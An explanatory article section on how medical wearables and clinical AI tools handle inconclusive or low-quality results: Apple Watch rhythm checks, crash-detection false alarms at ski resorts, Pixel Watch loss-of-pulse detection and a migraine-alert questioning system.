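Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians handle deferrals. After a deferral, the share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

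A better message would give the reason there is no score and the next step, such as "No sepsis score: last blood tests 20 hours old. Sepsis not ruled out. Repeat tests." A little evidence suggests that clinicians would respond to this kind of prompt. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied clinicians deciding whether to give patients fluids and found that moderate risk scores helped them decide when to gather more information. A hospital could test the message by showing it in a random selection of indeterminate cases and showing nothing in the others. It could then compare how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics and how many patients without it receive them unnecessarily.

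## Smartwatch heart-rhythm checks that return "inconclusive"

When a sepsis predictor returns "indeterminate", nearby nurses can examine the patient, but a smartwatch gives its results to a wearer who usually has no medical training and may be alone. The Apple Watch has two checks for atrial fibrillation, which handle a poor signal differently. The background check measures the pulse through the skin when conditions are good enough, and doesn't notify the wearer when they aren't. The ECG app makes a 30-second electrical recording when the wearer requests one, and reports if it can't classify the result.

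### Five irregular readings out of six

Apple (2020) describes the background check, which works as follows:

1. Every two to four hours, if the wearer is still enough, measure the intervals between heartbeats.
2. If the intervals are regular, wait for the next routine reading.
3. If they look irregular, take more readings as often as possible, but at least 15 minutes apart.
4. If five out of six readings in a row are irregular within 48 hours, counting the first, notify the wearer.
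5. If two readings are regular before that happens, go back to step 1.

Because the check is repeated, each reading can be fairly unreliable. Let q be the chance that a reading looks irregular. After the first irregular reading, the watch notifies the wearer if four more irregular readings arrive before two regular ones. The four can come in a row or with one regular reading among them, so the chance of a notification is q⁴ × (1 + 4(1 − q)).

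Repeating the reading before sending a notification can remove nearly all false alerts while losing few true ones. If noise makes 10% of readings from a healthy heart look irregular, the chance of a notification after the first irregular reading is about 0.05%. If the check recognises fibrillation in 90% of readings and the fibrillation continues, the chance is 92%.

Repeating readings works only if their errors are independent. A person without fibrillation whose heart often beats early might produce irregular readings 70% of the time, and would then have a 53% chance of a notification. Taking another reading later helps if the disturbance is temporary, but not if it comes from a permanent feature of the wearer's heart.

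In part of the Apple Heart Study, a large trial, 57 people received a notification while also wearing an ECG patch. The patch showed fibrillation in 45 of them (79%), another relevant arrhythmia in 11, and neither in one. All 57 had already received an earlier notification, so fibrillation was more common among them than among ordinary wearers. The share of notifications that correctly indicated fibrillation would probably be lower in the general public.

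The rule misses some fibrillation. Five readings at least 15 minutes apart take at least an hour, so a single shorter episode can't trigger a notification. The watch can also miss an episode that begins and ends between two routine readings, or one that occurs while the wearer is walking around. The patch detected fibrillation in 94 of the 226 people who wore it for about a week. Only 57 people received a notification in that time, so at least 37 of the 94 did not. Some of their episodes may have been brief.

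A wearer who gets no alerts can't tell whether the watch took a dozen regular readings that day or none. A line in the app such as "last successful reading: 9 hours ago" would show the difference without adding false alerts.

### "Inconclusive" and "poor recording"

For the second check, the wearer rests both arms and holds a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds. Version 2 of the ECG app can return two results that don't identify a rhythm. "Poor recording" means the signal is too bad to interpret, usually because of movement or weak contact. "Inconclusive" means the app has a signal but can't classify it as normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, its only two categories, or that the heart rate is below 50 or above 150 beats per minute.

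The two results call for different responses. Sitting still and tightening the strap may fix a poor recording, but won't help with a rhythm the app doesn't recognise. In *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, which tested 200 patients, the Apple Watch left 19 recordings unclassified. Only 4 were poor recordings, while 5 had a heart rate outside the app's range and 10 were inconclusive.

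Apple's *ECG App Instructions for Use*, as revised in July 2023 for version 1, treat both problems as "inconclusive". They list a loose watch, unsupported arms, electrical noise, an arrhythmia other than fibrillation and a heart rate that is too low or too high as possible causes. A few people also have physical conditions that prevent a good signal. The wearer is supposed to respond as follows:

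- After a poor recording, consider trying again, with a snug strap, a clean and dry wrist, and arms resting on a table or in the lap.
- If the resting heart rate is unexpectedly below 50 or above 120, talk to a doctor.
- With any symptoms or concerns, contact a doctor, and in an emergency call the emergency services.

The instructions don't say how many times to try, or what to do if every attempt is inconclusive and the wearer feels fine. Many such wearers will presumably give up, although they may be the ones with an unrecognised rhythm.

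### Who is left without an answer

Apple tested version 2 on people with heart conditions other than fibrillation, and found very uneven results:

| Condition | Recordings left unclassified | Share of the rest called fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate outside 50–150 | 94.8% | Not given |
| Bigeminy (every second beat comes early) | 92.5% | Not given |
| Frequent early beats from the lower chambers | 48.8% | 24.1% |
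| Mixed rhythm | 46.5% | 29.7% |
| Frequent early beats from the upper chambers | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| First-degree block (slow conduction between chambers) | 10.2% | 2.4% |

The app's heart-rate limits are deliberate, but a resting rate above 150 beats per minute can be more urgent than the atrial fibrillation it checks for. Someone with constant bigeminy could record repeatedly and rarely get a conclusive result.

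An inconclusive result is evidence about the wearer's heart, another case of informative missingness. Apple's second clinical trial compared the app with a standard 12-lead hospital ECG. The app called 2.1% of recordings inconclusive when the true rhythm was normal and 2.5% when it was atrial fibrillation. For other abnormal rhythms and heart rates outside the app's range, the share was 18.8%.

Suppose 10,000 wearers each make a recording, and that 200 have fibrillation, 200 have one of these other abnormalities and 9,600 have a normal rhythm. About 247 recordings would be inconclusive, including 38 from people with one of the other abnormalities, so an inconclusive result would raise the chance of such an abnormality from 2% to about 15%.

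"Poor recording" results were also more common with other abnormalities, appearing in 13.0% of those recordings compared with 3.0% of normal ones. In the same example, such a result would raise the chance of another abnormality from 2% to about 8%. These estimates are rough because the trial had only 69 recordings in the "other" group, of which 13 were inconclusive and 9 poor. They are still a good reason not to assume that a failed recording is always caused by the strap.

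Apple also found more unreadable recordings among people whose hearts produce a weak signal between the two arms, particularly those with a low body mass index. Sweat after exercise had a similar effect. A thin person may get fewer readable results for a harmless reason, which the app can't easily distinguish from a harmful one.

### Three ways to count an inconclusive result

A study of 296 people at an Irish teaching hospital, published in *Heart Rhythm* in November 2025, shows how much the measured accuracy of the watch depends on how inconclusive results are scored. The investigators scored the same Apple Watch recordings in three ways. When they excluded inconclusive results, sensitivity for fibrillation was 96.1% and specificity was 97.9%. When they counted them as errors, the figures fell to 78.1% and 81.0%. When they allowed up to three attempts, which is closer to what a wearer might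 do, the figures were 92.2% and 91.0%.

In terms of the earlier cost example, leaving out inconclusive results gives a deferral no penalty, while counting them as errors gives it the same penalty as a wrong answer. The right penalty is usually between the two, depending on whether the wearer tries again and whether anybody looks at the recording if that fails.

Other studies show similar drops. Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, tested 74 patients in Amsterdam before and after cardioversion, an electric shock that restores a normal rhythm. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* gives that study's results under the other two methods. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes a study of 734 patients by Racine and colleagues.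 Outside Amsterdam, specificity dropped most in *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring* (Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025), which analysed recordings from 483 people with cardiovascular disease at three British hospitals.

The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second:

| Study | Inconclusive results left out | Counted as errors | Up to three attempts |
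|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, version 1 trial | 98.3% / 99.6% | 85.2% / 90.5% | Not given |
| *Heart Rhythm* study | 96.1% / 97.9% | 78.1% / 81.0% | 92.2% / 91.0% |
| Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues | 93.5% / 100% | 66.2% / 73.4% | 94.6% / 100% |
| Racine and colleagues | 88% / 98% | 69% / 81% | Not given |
| Briosa e Gala and colleagues | 84.8% / 91.7% | 69.1% / 72.6% | Not given |

The company's trial has the best figures in the "counted as errors" column, partly because staff helped participants position the watch and let them practise. They also had either fibrillation or no known rhythm problem, while the British patients had a wide range of heart conditions.

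Products with similar accuracy on the recordings they interpret can differ widely in how many they leave uninterpreted, so a buyer would need to know both figures. Another study in *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* found 100% accuracy for a Withings watch and 97% for the KardiaMobile 6L, a handheld recorder, but the watch left 5% of recordings uninterpreted and the recorder left 31%.

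In the *Heart Rhythm* figures, the drop from the first method to the second implies that about 18% of first recordings were inconclusive. If each new attempt had an independent 18% chance of failing, fewer than 1% of people would still lack a result after three. If later answers were also as accurate as the first ones, sensitivity and specificity would be above 95%. The actual figures were 3 and 6 points lower, respectively, than this calculation predicts. Either some people kept getting inconclusive results, or later answers were less accurate.

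Repeat recordings worked much better for the Amsterdam patients. Nearly all of them had either fibrillation or a normal rhythm, so most of their failed recordings probably had a temporary cause, such as movement. Trying again is good advice for such people, but each further failure makes a temporary cause less likely. After three failures, somebody should look at the recording.

### Better reading or more guessing?

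The *Heart Rhythm* study also tested a neural network from PulseAI, a Belfast company that helped fund the work. On the same recordings, it gave 92% fewer inconclusive results than the watch's own algorithm, which would cut the rate from about 18% to about 1.5%. Its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 96.1%, even with the remaining inconclusive results counted as errors.

PulseAI (2026) announced on 5 November that the FDA had cleared its arrhythmia software for wearables. Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026), a local news report, presents the 92% reduction as a way to save clinicians' time. The clearance was a 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance doesn't establish whether the software reads difficult recordings better or guesses more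 often, since any program can eliminate inconclusive results by always choosing the more likely answer.

To tell whether PulseAI's network was reading the heart rhythm or guessing, we need to know how often it was right on the recordings that Apple's algorithm left unclassified. The study's overall figures are enough to calculate a minimum. Apple's algorithm classified about 81% of the recordings from people with fibrillation. Even if PulseAI's network got all of those right, it must have got at least 91% of the rest right to reach 98.4% for the whole group. The same calculation gives at least 77% for people without fibrillation. Random guessing would have given about 50% in both groups, so the network was mostly reading the rhythm.

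Doctors' results suggest that most unclassified recordings are readable. Briosa e Gala and colleagues asked cardiologists to interpret the 97 recordings that the watch had left unclassified, and the cardiologists identified the correct rhythm in 74 (76%). In Amsterdam, a doctor's review reduced the unclassifiable share from 27.9% to 1.6%, a fall of 94%. PulseAI's 92% could therefore plausibly be reached without much guessing, at least for similar patients.

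The network was also more consistent across repeated recordings. It scored 0.96 and the watch's algorithm 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that guessed on noisy recordings would often give conflicting results, so the high score suggests the network was not simply guessing. But a consistent program can still make the same mistake every time, such as calling harmless early beats fibrillation.

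Rhythms that fit neither category are a harder test. Briosa e Gala and colleagues compared the watch with the CART Ring, a finger-worn recorder. The ring left 1.9% of recordings unclassified, and the watch left 20.1%. Patient Care Online's *Skylabs smart ring outperforms Apple Watch for atrial fibrillation detection* notes that the small number of attempts may have inflated these shares. The two devices were almost equally accurate on the recordings each classified, so at first sight the ring simply classifies more recordings.

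The comparison looks different for 24 people who had a regular heart rate but also had atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, two other abnormal rhythms of the upper chambers. The watch classified 12 of them as normal and 1 as having fibrillation, and left 11 unclassified. The ring classified all 24, 5 as having fibrillation and 19 as free of it. "Not fibrillation" was technically correct for those 19, but it would have reassured people who had a heart condition. If a program can only report "fibrillation" or "not fibrillation", either result could mislead such a person, so an inconclusive result is better here.

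Version 2 of Apple's own app shows both effects. It raised the upper limit on heart rate from 120 to 150, so it now classifies recordings that version 1 had to leave unclassified. In the second trial, 206 of the 481 fibrillation recordings that the app classified had a heart rate between 100 and 150, and it misclassified only 7 of the 481 as a normal rhythm. But of the 69 recordings with another abnormality, it classified 37 as fibrillation.

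Apple's headline specificity of 99.3% excludes those 37. It would be about 92% if it included every classified recording from people without fibrillation, which happens to match the British result. Some of these false alerts may still be useful, because a doctor who investigates one may find the other abnormality. But a developer who reports fewer inconclusive results should also report what happened to people with other rhythms. A simple additional test would be to run the software on recordings that contain only noise, where the right answer is always "cannot tell".

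### Darker skin and unreliable pulse readings

The ECG app measures electricity, so skin colour should make little difference to it. Skin colour is more likely to affect the background check, which uses green light that the pigment melanin absorbs strongly. Less light returns from darker skin, so the pulse is harder to detect. The watch compensates by brightening its light, making its sensor more sensitive and changing how often it samples.

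Apple compared sensitivity and specificity across skin types and tones in 1.3 million readings from 1,124 people and found no significant differences. But only about 55 participants, just under 5%, had the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin. Readings from the same wrist tend to share the same errors, so even with this many readings, Apple could have missed a moderate difference.

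The test's sensitivity and specificity also describe only the readings that the watch could classify. A watch could be equally accurate for everyone and still obtain fewer usable readings from darker skin. Under the five-of-six rule, those wearers would wait longer for a notification, and more of their episodes would end before the fifth irregular reading. The company could show whether this happens by publishing the number of successful readings per day for each skin type. Independent studies need a more varied group than the British study, in which 97% of the patients were white.

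A pulse sensor would be more useful if it could also estimate how uncertain each reading is. But in the simulations described at the start, the neural network's uncertainty gave little warning that a shifted sensor was masking fibrillation.

Some commercial software uses a cruder check. Innolitics' summary of an FDA clearance describes a PreemptiveAI program that measures pulse rate from a 30-second video of a fingertip on a phone's camera. The program divides the signal into overlapping 10-second windows, tests the quality of each and averages the pulse rates from those that pass. If none pass, it shows "Low Signal Quality" instead of a number.

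This is a good way to avoid reporting nonsense, but it reduces uncertainty to a yes or a no. If only one window passes, the user sees the same kind of number as when they all do. The spread between the windows would be an easy way to estimate uncertainty, since rates of 71, 72 and 71 are more reliable than 58, 90 and 66. The five-of-six rule also uses agreement, but over a longer period, requiring readings to agree before the watch reports anything.

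### How much wearers trust the result

Doctors tend to treat a watch's result as a reason to test further. In *Wearable Technologies* (August 2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, a clinician describes using a watch ECG as a preliminary sign of fibrillation and confirming it with a 12-lead ECG. Most of the clinicians and manufacturers interviewed saw wearables as tools for spotting possible problems, not as a replacement for a clinician's diagnosis.

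Whether wearers are equally cautious is much less clear. GAO relied on interviews, published research and site visits, and did not test how people react to a reading. It did find that wearers might misjudge one because manufacturers of wellness devices, which the FDA does not review, don't have to publish how they tested their products or what they found. Stakeholders told the agency that neither patients nor clinicians are fully informed as a result. The FDA has reviewed the Apple Watch's rhythm checks, which have published error rates, but wearers can't be expected to know which of their watch's features this applies to.

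Trusting the watch too much would probably do the most harm after a normal result. Half of the 24 British patients with a regular but abnormal rhythm would have seen "sinus rhythm", the medical term for a normal rhythm. Apple warns that this result does not rule out an arrhythmia and that the app cannot detect a heart attack. Someone with chest pain who gets a reassuring result may not remember a warning from the setup screens.

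Some wearers may also take "inconclusive" to mean that the watch found nothing wrong, just as some clinicians in the earlier experiment may have taken an AI's deferral to mean that the illness was absent. Others might read too much into the result and be frightened. A study that followed wearers after an inconclusive result could measure how common each reaction is.

Doctors can prepare patients for inconclusive results. The American College of Cardiology's checklist for clinicians whose patients use an Apple Watch includes discussing which arrhythmias and symptoms the patient will track. The doctor and patient could also agree on when to send in recordings, such as after three inconclusive results at rest. The ECG app makes this easy because it saves every recording and can export it as a PDF. The doctor can then examine the original signal, which COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label does not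 provide.

Doctors would struggle to read every inconclusive recording because there could be so many. Love Ballymena cites an estimate that companies sold 164 million smartwatches in 2025. Not all of them can record an ECG, but if 1% of the buyers needed a doctor to read their recordings, that would be 1.6 million people. A second algorithm such as PulseAI's could analyze the inconclusive recordings first and send doctors only those it also can't classify and those that show signs of fibrillation. Before anyone relied on it to reassure the remaining users, it would need testing on people with bigeminy, flutter and the other rhythms the first algorithm often leaves unclassified.

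## Watches and phones that call for help after a fall, a crash or a lost pulse

The Apple Watch's heart-rhythm checks end with a message that the wearer can ignore. Other features on watches and phones automatically call the emergency services when someone seems to have had a bad fall, a car crash or a cardiac arrest. A false alarm occupies a dispatcher and sometimes a rescue team, while a missed emergency can leave an unconscious person without help.

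The best-known false calls happened when a phone's sensors accurately measured violent movement while its owner was skiing or riding a roller coaster, so poor signals did not cause them.

### Crashes without a car

Fall detection relies mainly on an accelerometer, which measures sudden changes in speed, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. A hard fall usually appears as a drop, an impact and then stillness. The Apple Watch calls for help by itself only if the wearer hardly moves for about a minute afterwards.

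Crash detection, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 14 in 2022, also uses satellite positioning to check whether the phone was travelling at speed before it stopped, the microphone to pick up the noise of an impact, and a pressure sensor that can register airbags inflating. Combining these signals prevents many false alerts. For example, a phone that falls off a table records a sharp jolt, but it wasn't moving at 50 km/h beforehand.

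A skier's fall or a braking roller coaster can match much of the pattern of a car crash, with high speed, a sudden stop and a lot of noise. Apple developed its crash detection on driving and crash data, so these inputs are out-of-distribution, and they would have passed a signal quality check.

The chance that a violent stop is a car crash also depends on context, and is quite high on a motorway but almost zero on a ski run. A skier who stops that violently may still be badly hurt, so the phone can't ignore every jolt at a ski resort.

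### What the dispatch centres received

The first reports came from amusement parks. According to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), a summary of a local television report, an Ohio dispatch centre received 12 automated calls in three weeks from people riding a roller coaster at the Kings Island park.

Ski resorts produced far more automated calls. The Colorado radio station KUNC (2023) reported 15 to 20 a day from the four ski areas in Pitkin County. iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reported that the emergency centre in nearby Summit County received 71 in one weekend, none of them for a real emergency. The positive predictive value there was therefore probably below about 4%.

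Dispatchers have to check each automatic call before they can rule out an emergency. In Summit County, they called the skier back and sent ski patrollers to the location if nobody answered. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* describes Cook County, Minnesota, which has about 5,200 residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time. An official there estimated that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls.

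Some centres found a quicker way to handle the calls. The sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told The Colorado Sun that dispatchers could often screen them and did not ring back unless something else suggested trouble. This practice makes alarm fatigue a procedure. It is reasonable when nearly every call is false, but it means that an unconscious skier's call needs a second sign of trouble to get a response.

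Apple said it had adjusted crash detection in iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, both released in late 2022, to reduce false calls. It also sent four employees to observe Summit County dispatchers for a day. MacRumors (2023) reported both steps in February and said it was unclear whether the updates had reduced calls from skiers. A sheriff's office employee had described a drop over the Christmas holidays, but that is weak evidence without counts of calls and skiers.

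Some ski resorts put up signs to ask visitors to update their devices or switch off crash detection, according to Android Authority. Switching it off prevents false calls on the slopes, but anyone who forgets to switch it back on will drive home without it.

Dispatchers also said they rarely saw the problem with Android devices, some of which had offered crash detection for longer. Android's software may handle skiing better, or fewer skiers may have carried an Android phone with the feature turned on.

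### When silence is a reason to call

Before calling, these devices sound an alarm and show a countdown that the owner can cancel. They defer to the owner but, unusually, call emergency services if the owner doesn't respond. In John Follon's case, nobody went to check his detached heart monitor, and the unanswered request led to no further action.

Calling for help by default when the wearer doesn't respond makes sense if people who are unhurt nearly always respond. Suppose 1% of the hard falls a watch detects leave the wearer unable to respond. If 98% of the other wearers cancel the countdown, the chance of an emergency after an unanswered countdown is about 34%, up from 1% before it. If only half of them cancel, the chance is about 2%.

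Skiing belongs in the second group. The phone is in a pocket under a thick jacket, and its owner is wearing a helmet and gloves. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) mentions a snowmobiler who apparently could not hear the alarm over the engine, and a skier who heard an alarm but didn't know what it was. The skier carried on down the slope when it stopped after about 30 seconds.

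If the skier doesn't answer a dispatcher's call, that adds little evidence of an injury, because someone who missed the countdown with the phone in a pocket will probably miss the call too. The phone's movement would be more useful. If it keeps travelling downhill and then goes up a chairlift, the skier is probably fine.

A watch has an advantage over a phone because it can vibrate against the skin. But a cancelled countdown doesn't prove the user is safe, since someone with a head injury may press the button out of confusion or habit.

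### A stopped heart or a loose strap

Google's Pixel Watch uses a countdown for a much rarer emergency. Its loss-of-pulse feature checks whether blood has stopped pulsing through the wrist, and calls for help if the wearer doesn't respond. It is meant to help people whose hearts stop when nobody is there. In the Seattle area, about 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that somebody witnesses, compared with 4% when nobody does.

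As with asystole alarms in intensive care, a missing pulse can mean a stopped heart or just a sensor problem, in this case a loose strap or a watch left on a bedside table. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, summarise the research that Google published in *Nature* that year and explain how the watch separates these cases:

1. Look for a sudden, large drop in the pulse signal from the green light, together with stillness.
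2. Use a neural network to estimate, from the pulse and motion signals, the probability that a pulse was present and has stopped.
3. Turn on additional lights and light detectors, with different colours and settings, to search for a weak pulse that the green light missed.
4. If all three checks suggest a lost pulse, vibrate and ask whether the wearer is all right.
5. If there is no response, sound a loud alarm and start a countdown.
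6. If there is still no response, call the emergency services and play a message with the wearer's location.

The first check should rule out most removed watches, because taking a watch off moves it. The third should identify many loose watches, because red or infrared light may still detect a weak pulse.

These checks can't rule out every false alarm. Someone who falls asleep on one arm could restrict the blood flow to that wrist while lying still. The sensor would record much the same signal as in a cardiac arrest, and the device could distinguish the two only by whether the wearer responded.

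According to Google's current instructions, movement or a returning pulse dismisses the first prompt, which lasts about 15 seconds. During the 20-second countdown that follows, moving the wrist has no effect, and the wearer must tap the screen. This precaution is sensible because people sometimes jerk or twitch just after their heart stops.

The two prompts take 35 seconds in total. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, so this delay lowers it by roughly 4–6%.

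### Testing with a tourniquet

Cardiac arrest is so rare that researchers would need millions of person-years of observation to record a few hundred cases. Google's team instead began with patients who wore a watch while doctors tested their implanted defibrillators, a procedure that briefly stops the heart from pumping. The pulse signal at the wrist looked similar to the signal from a healthy person whose arm was in an inflated tourniquet, so the team used tourniquets for most of the work.

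The team trained and tested the software on simulated pulse loss in 99 people and on more than 100,000 hours of ordinary wear by hundreds of others. It then ran four studies of the finished feature. Two measured false calls in daily life and found one in just over 21 person-years. The other two measured sensitivity while participants acted out situations such as collapsing or losing their pulse during sleep.

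The FDA cleared the feature in February 2025. Its summary (FDA, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 69.3% in 135 people, or 64.5% after adjusting for performance following a simulated collapse. The watch therefore missed about a third of the simulated arrests.

In real use, the watch will also miss some pulse losses because it analyses data only when the wearer is still and the signal is good enough. It does not tell the wearer when it abstains. According to the FDA summary, the absence of an alert does not mean the wearer's pulse never stopped. The feature is not intended for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease, although they are the most likely to need it. A monitor that works only some of the time could falsely reassure them, and some need a medical device instead.

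Shah and Sunshine say that sensitivity did not differ appreciably by skin tone. But only 4 of the 135 participants had one of the two darkest tones on the ten-point Monk scale, so the main study provides little evidence about that group.

### A million wearers

The FDA summary also includes data from real use. The watch placed an average of one call per 75 person-years, so a million people who wore it for a year would generate about 13,300 calls. The two estimates from before the launch are higher:

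| Evidence | Rate | Calls per year from a million wearers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA study of 131 people | A false alert on 0.035% of days | About 128,000, if each led to a call |
| Google's two studies of daily life | 1 false call in 21 person-years | About 48,000 |
| Real use | 1 call of any kind in 75 person-years | About 13,300 |

Each of the first two rates seems to be based on a single false call, so the third is the most reliable. It equals about 37 calls a day, roughly twice as many as Pitkin County received from its four ski areas. That number would be much easier to handle across a whole country than in one county.

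*Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) puts the incidence of cardiac arrest outside hospital at 50 to 100 cases per 100,000 people a year. That is 500 to 1,000 arrests a year among a million typical people. If the watch detected two thirds of them, between 2.5% and 5% of its calls would be genuine. The true share is probably lower, because people at high risk aren't supposed to use the feature and people don't wear their watches all the time.

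Asking the wearer before calling for help prevents most false calls. Users dismissed more than 98% of the prompts, so there were at least 50 prompts for every call. That works out to one prompt per wearer about every 18 months, and at most 0.1% of prompts would be for real cardiac arrests. If the wearer doesn't respond, the probability of a real arrest rises about fiftyfold.

About half of cardiac arrests outside hospital have a witness, who would probably call for help anyway. The calls that make a difference might therefore be 1–2.5% of the total. At 2%, calling is worthwhile if failing to call for a real arrest does at least 49 times as much harm as a false call. Most people would accept that ratio, since a false call usually takes a few minutes of a dispatcher's time and a missed arrest is nearly always fatal.

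The number of lives saved is harder to estimate. If detecting an unwitnessed arrest raised the chance of survival by the full 16-point difference seen in Seattle, a million watches would save about 27 to 54 people a year. This estimate is optimistic because a witness can start chest compressions immediately, while a watch can only call an ambulance, whose crew may find the door locked.

The rate of false calls seems to have stayed low. In UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026), an interview published in May by a university in Milan, Jake Sunshine says that the rate has been lower than in the research before launch, and that emergency services have not complained of excess calls. However, Sunshine works for Google, and a lack of complaints does not show how many false calls there were. Dispatch centres could count them, because the watch's message states that it detected a loss of pulse.

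### Evidence from real cardiac arrests

Edgar and colleagues criticise the evidence for the Pixel Watch because its developers tested it only on simulated arrests. They also point out that the software checks for a sudden loss of pulse. In 60–80% of arrests outside hospital, the heart has a rhythm that a defibrillator can't correct, and in some of these the blood pressure falls gradually first. The check for a sudden loss, which helps to exclude loose watches, may therefore also exclude some real arrests.

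Their own study tested a wristband on intensive care patients whose doctors were withdrawing life support because there was no prospect of recovery. The software first checks for a pulse signal at least 67% weaker than in the previous two hours. It then calculates a signal quality index and raises an alert if the signal stays weak and its quality stays poor for 20 seconds. Poor signal quality therefore helps trigger an alert, whereas most of the monitors described earlier withhold alerts when quality is poor.

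The wristband detected all 23 arrests in the final test group and raised one false alert in 172.5 hours. These patients were sedated and still, so the result is weak evidence of how the band would perform in daily life. Even at this rate, someone who wore it constantly would get about 51 false alerts a year. In all three false alerts across the whole study, the red and infrared signals still showed a pulse, which supports Google's decision to check several colours of light before alerting.

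Demirel, Akay and colleagues (2026) show in *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* how hard it is to detect a lost pulse without a series of checks. They used an inflated cuff to stop the blood flow to the forearms of 20 healthy people, confirmed by ultrasound that it had stopped, and also recorded watches that nobody was wearing. Their best software classified up to 97.1% of the recordings correctly as pulse loss, normal wear or an unworn watch. It still produced one false detection an hour, which would be far too many if each one led to a call for help.

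Recordings of real arrests are beginning to appear. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an 82-year-old man who died in intensive care while wearing a Samsung watch. The researchers ran their software afterwards, and it raised an alert when his average blood pressure had fallen to 9 mmHg but he still had a faint pulse. They argue that this was the right moment, but accept that alerting earlier produces more false alarms.

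*Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable*, also from 2026, describes a person who went into cardiac arrest while cycling alone. The wristband recorded the pulse disappearing 8 to 10 seconds before the fall. Software that required stillness at the exact moment the pulse stopped would have missed this arrest, so the checks have to allow for a delay between losing the pulse and becoming still.

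Edgar and colleagues note that the European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines recommend using such devices only in formal research programmes. Google now offers the feature in 16 countries, most of them European. The positions differ because the guidelines treat the watch as a medical intervention, which needs proof of benefit in real patients, while Google compares it with having no witness, in which case almost everyone dies. Google's comparison is reasonable for someone who lives alone, as long as false calls stay rare and the wearer doesn't rely on the watch. Only a study of real emergencies can show whether the watch saves lives.

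### Asking more than one question

The Pixel Watch in effect checks only whether the wearer can respond. For slower conditions, a device has time to ask several questions. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a program that checks another system's alerts by asking about symptoms. Chakraborty tested it for 60 days on one real user, a 34-year-old woman with frequent migraines.

The user wore a Fitbit, and a deliberately crude rule flagged a possible migraine if her heart-rate variability was unusually low, she had slept badly or she reported high stress. Hermes then worked as follows:

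1. Estimate the probability of a migraine from the user's history, the time of day and the reliability of the rule.
2. Choose the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. A language model (GPT-4) puts it into natural words but doesn't choose it or interpret the answer.
3. Update the probability with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. This is how much more common the answer is before a migraine than at other times.
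4. Alert if the probability is above 70%, and stay silent if it is below 20%.
5. Otherwise ask another question, up to a limit of five. If the answer is still unclear, stay silent.

On day 23, the starting probability was 45%, or odds of 0.82 to 1. The user had noticed no visual disturbance (a ratio of 0.5), which lowered the probability to 29%. Light was bothering her more than usual (3.2), which raised it to 57%. She then reported a mild throbbing in her left temple (4.1), which raised it to 84%, and Hermes sent an alert. The migraine reached her definition of an attack 1.7 hours later.

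The original rule would have sent an alert 4.5 hours before the attack. Hermes sent its alert after the user had told it that her head was throbbing, so she may not have needed a warning. Her diary was also the only record of when she had a migraine, so she supplied both the answers and the outcome.

Hermes treats an unanswered question as missing data, whereas an emergency countdown treats silence as evidence of danger. Hermes's approach suits migraine because people fail to answer for many ordinary reasons. The user answered 78% of the questions and missed the rest mostly when she was asleep or busy. But the approach can still cause Hermes to miss a state. On day 17, Hermes began sending questions at 23:50, she answered one of three before falling asleep, and a migraine began at 06:30.

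### Were the questions worth it?

The original rule flagged all 18 migraines and raised 29 false alerts. With Hermes, the user was warned of 16 of the migraines and got 2 false alerts. She answered or ignored 141 questions, about five for each false alert avoided, and rated their burden 2.1 out of 7.

Chakraborty used interviews to set a penalty of 5 for a false alert, 3 for a missed migraine and 0.5 for a question, but does not add up the totals. The table does so for Hermes, for the two alternatives that Chakraborty tested and for a device that never alerts:

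| Method | Migraines flagged | False alerts | Questions | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert every time the rule is met | 18 | 29 | 0 | 145 |
| Ask the same five questions every time | 15 | 9 | 235 | 171.5 |
| Hermes | 16 | 2 | 141 | 86.5 |
| Alert only if two warning signs occur together | 12 | 4 | 0 | 38 |
| Never alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |

Under these penalties, Hermes does much better than the original rule but worse than a stricter rule with no questions, and worse even than never alerting. Questions account for 70.5 of its 86.5 penalty points. It would beat the stricter rule if the penalty for a question were below about 0.16, which is possible, since the user did not find the questions very annoying. It would also come out ahead if a missed migraine were between about three and six times as bad as a false alert, as it might be for someone whose attacks are severe and respond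 well to early treatment.

All of these findings come from one enthusiastic user over two months, and some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, the reduction in false alerts is 34% in the abstract but 93% in the results. The counts in the table come from the detailed results and could easily change in a larger trial.

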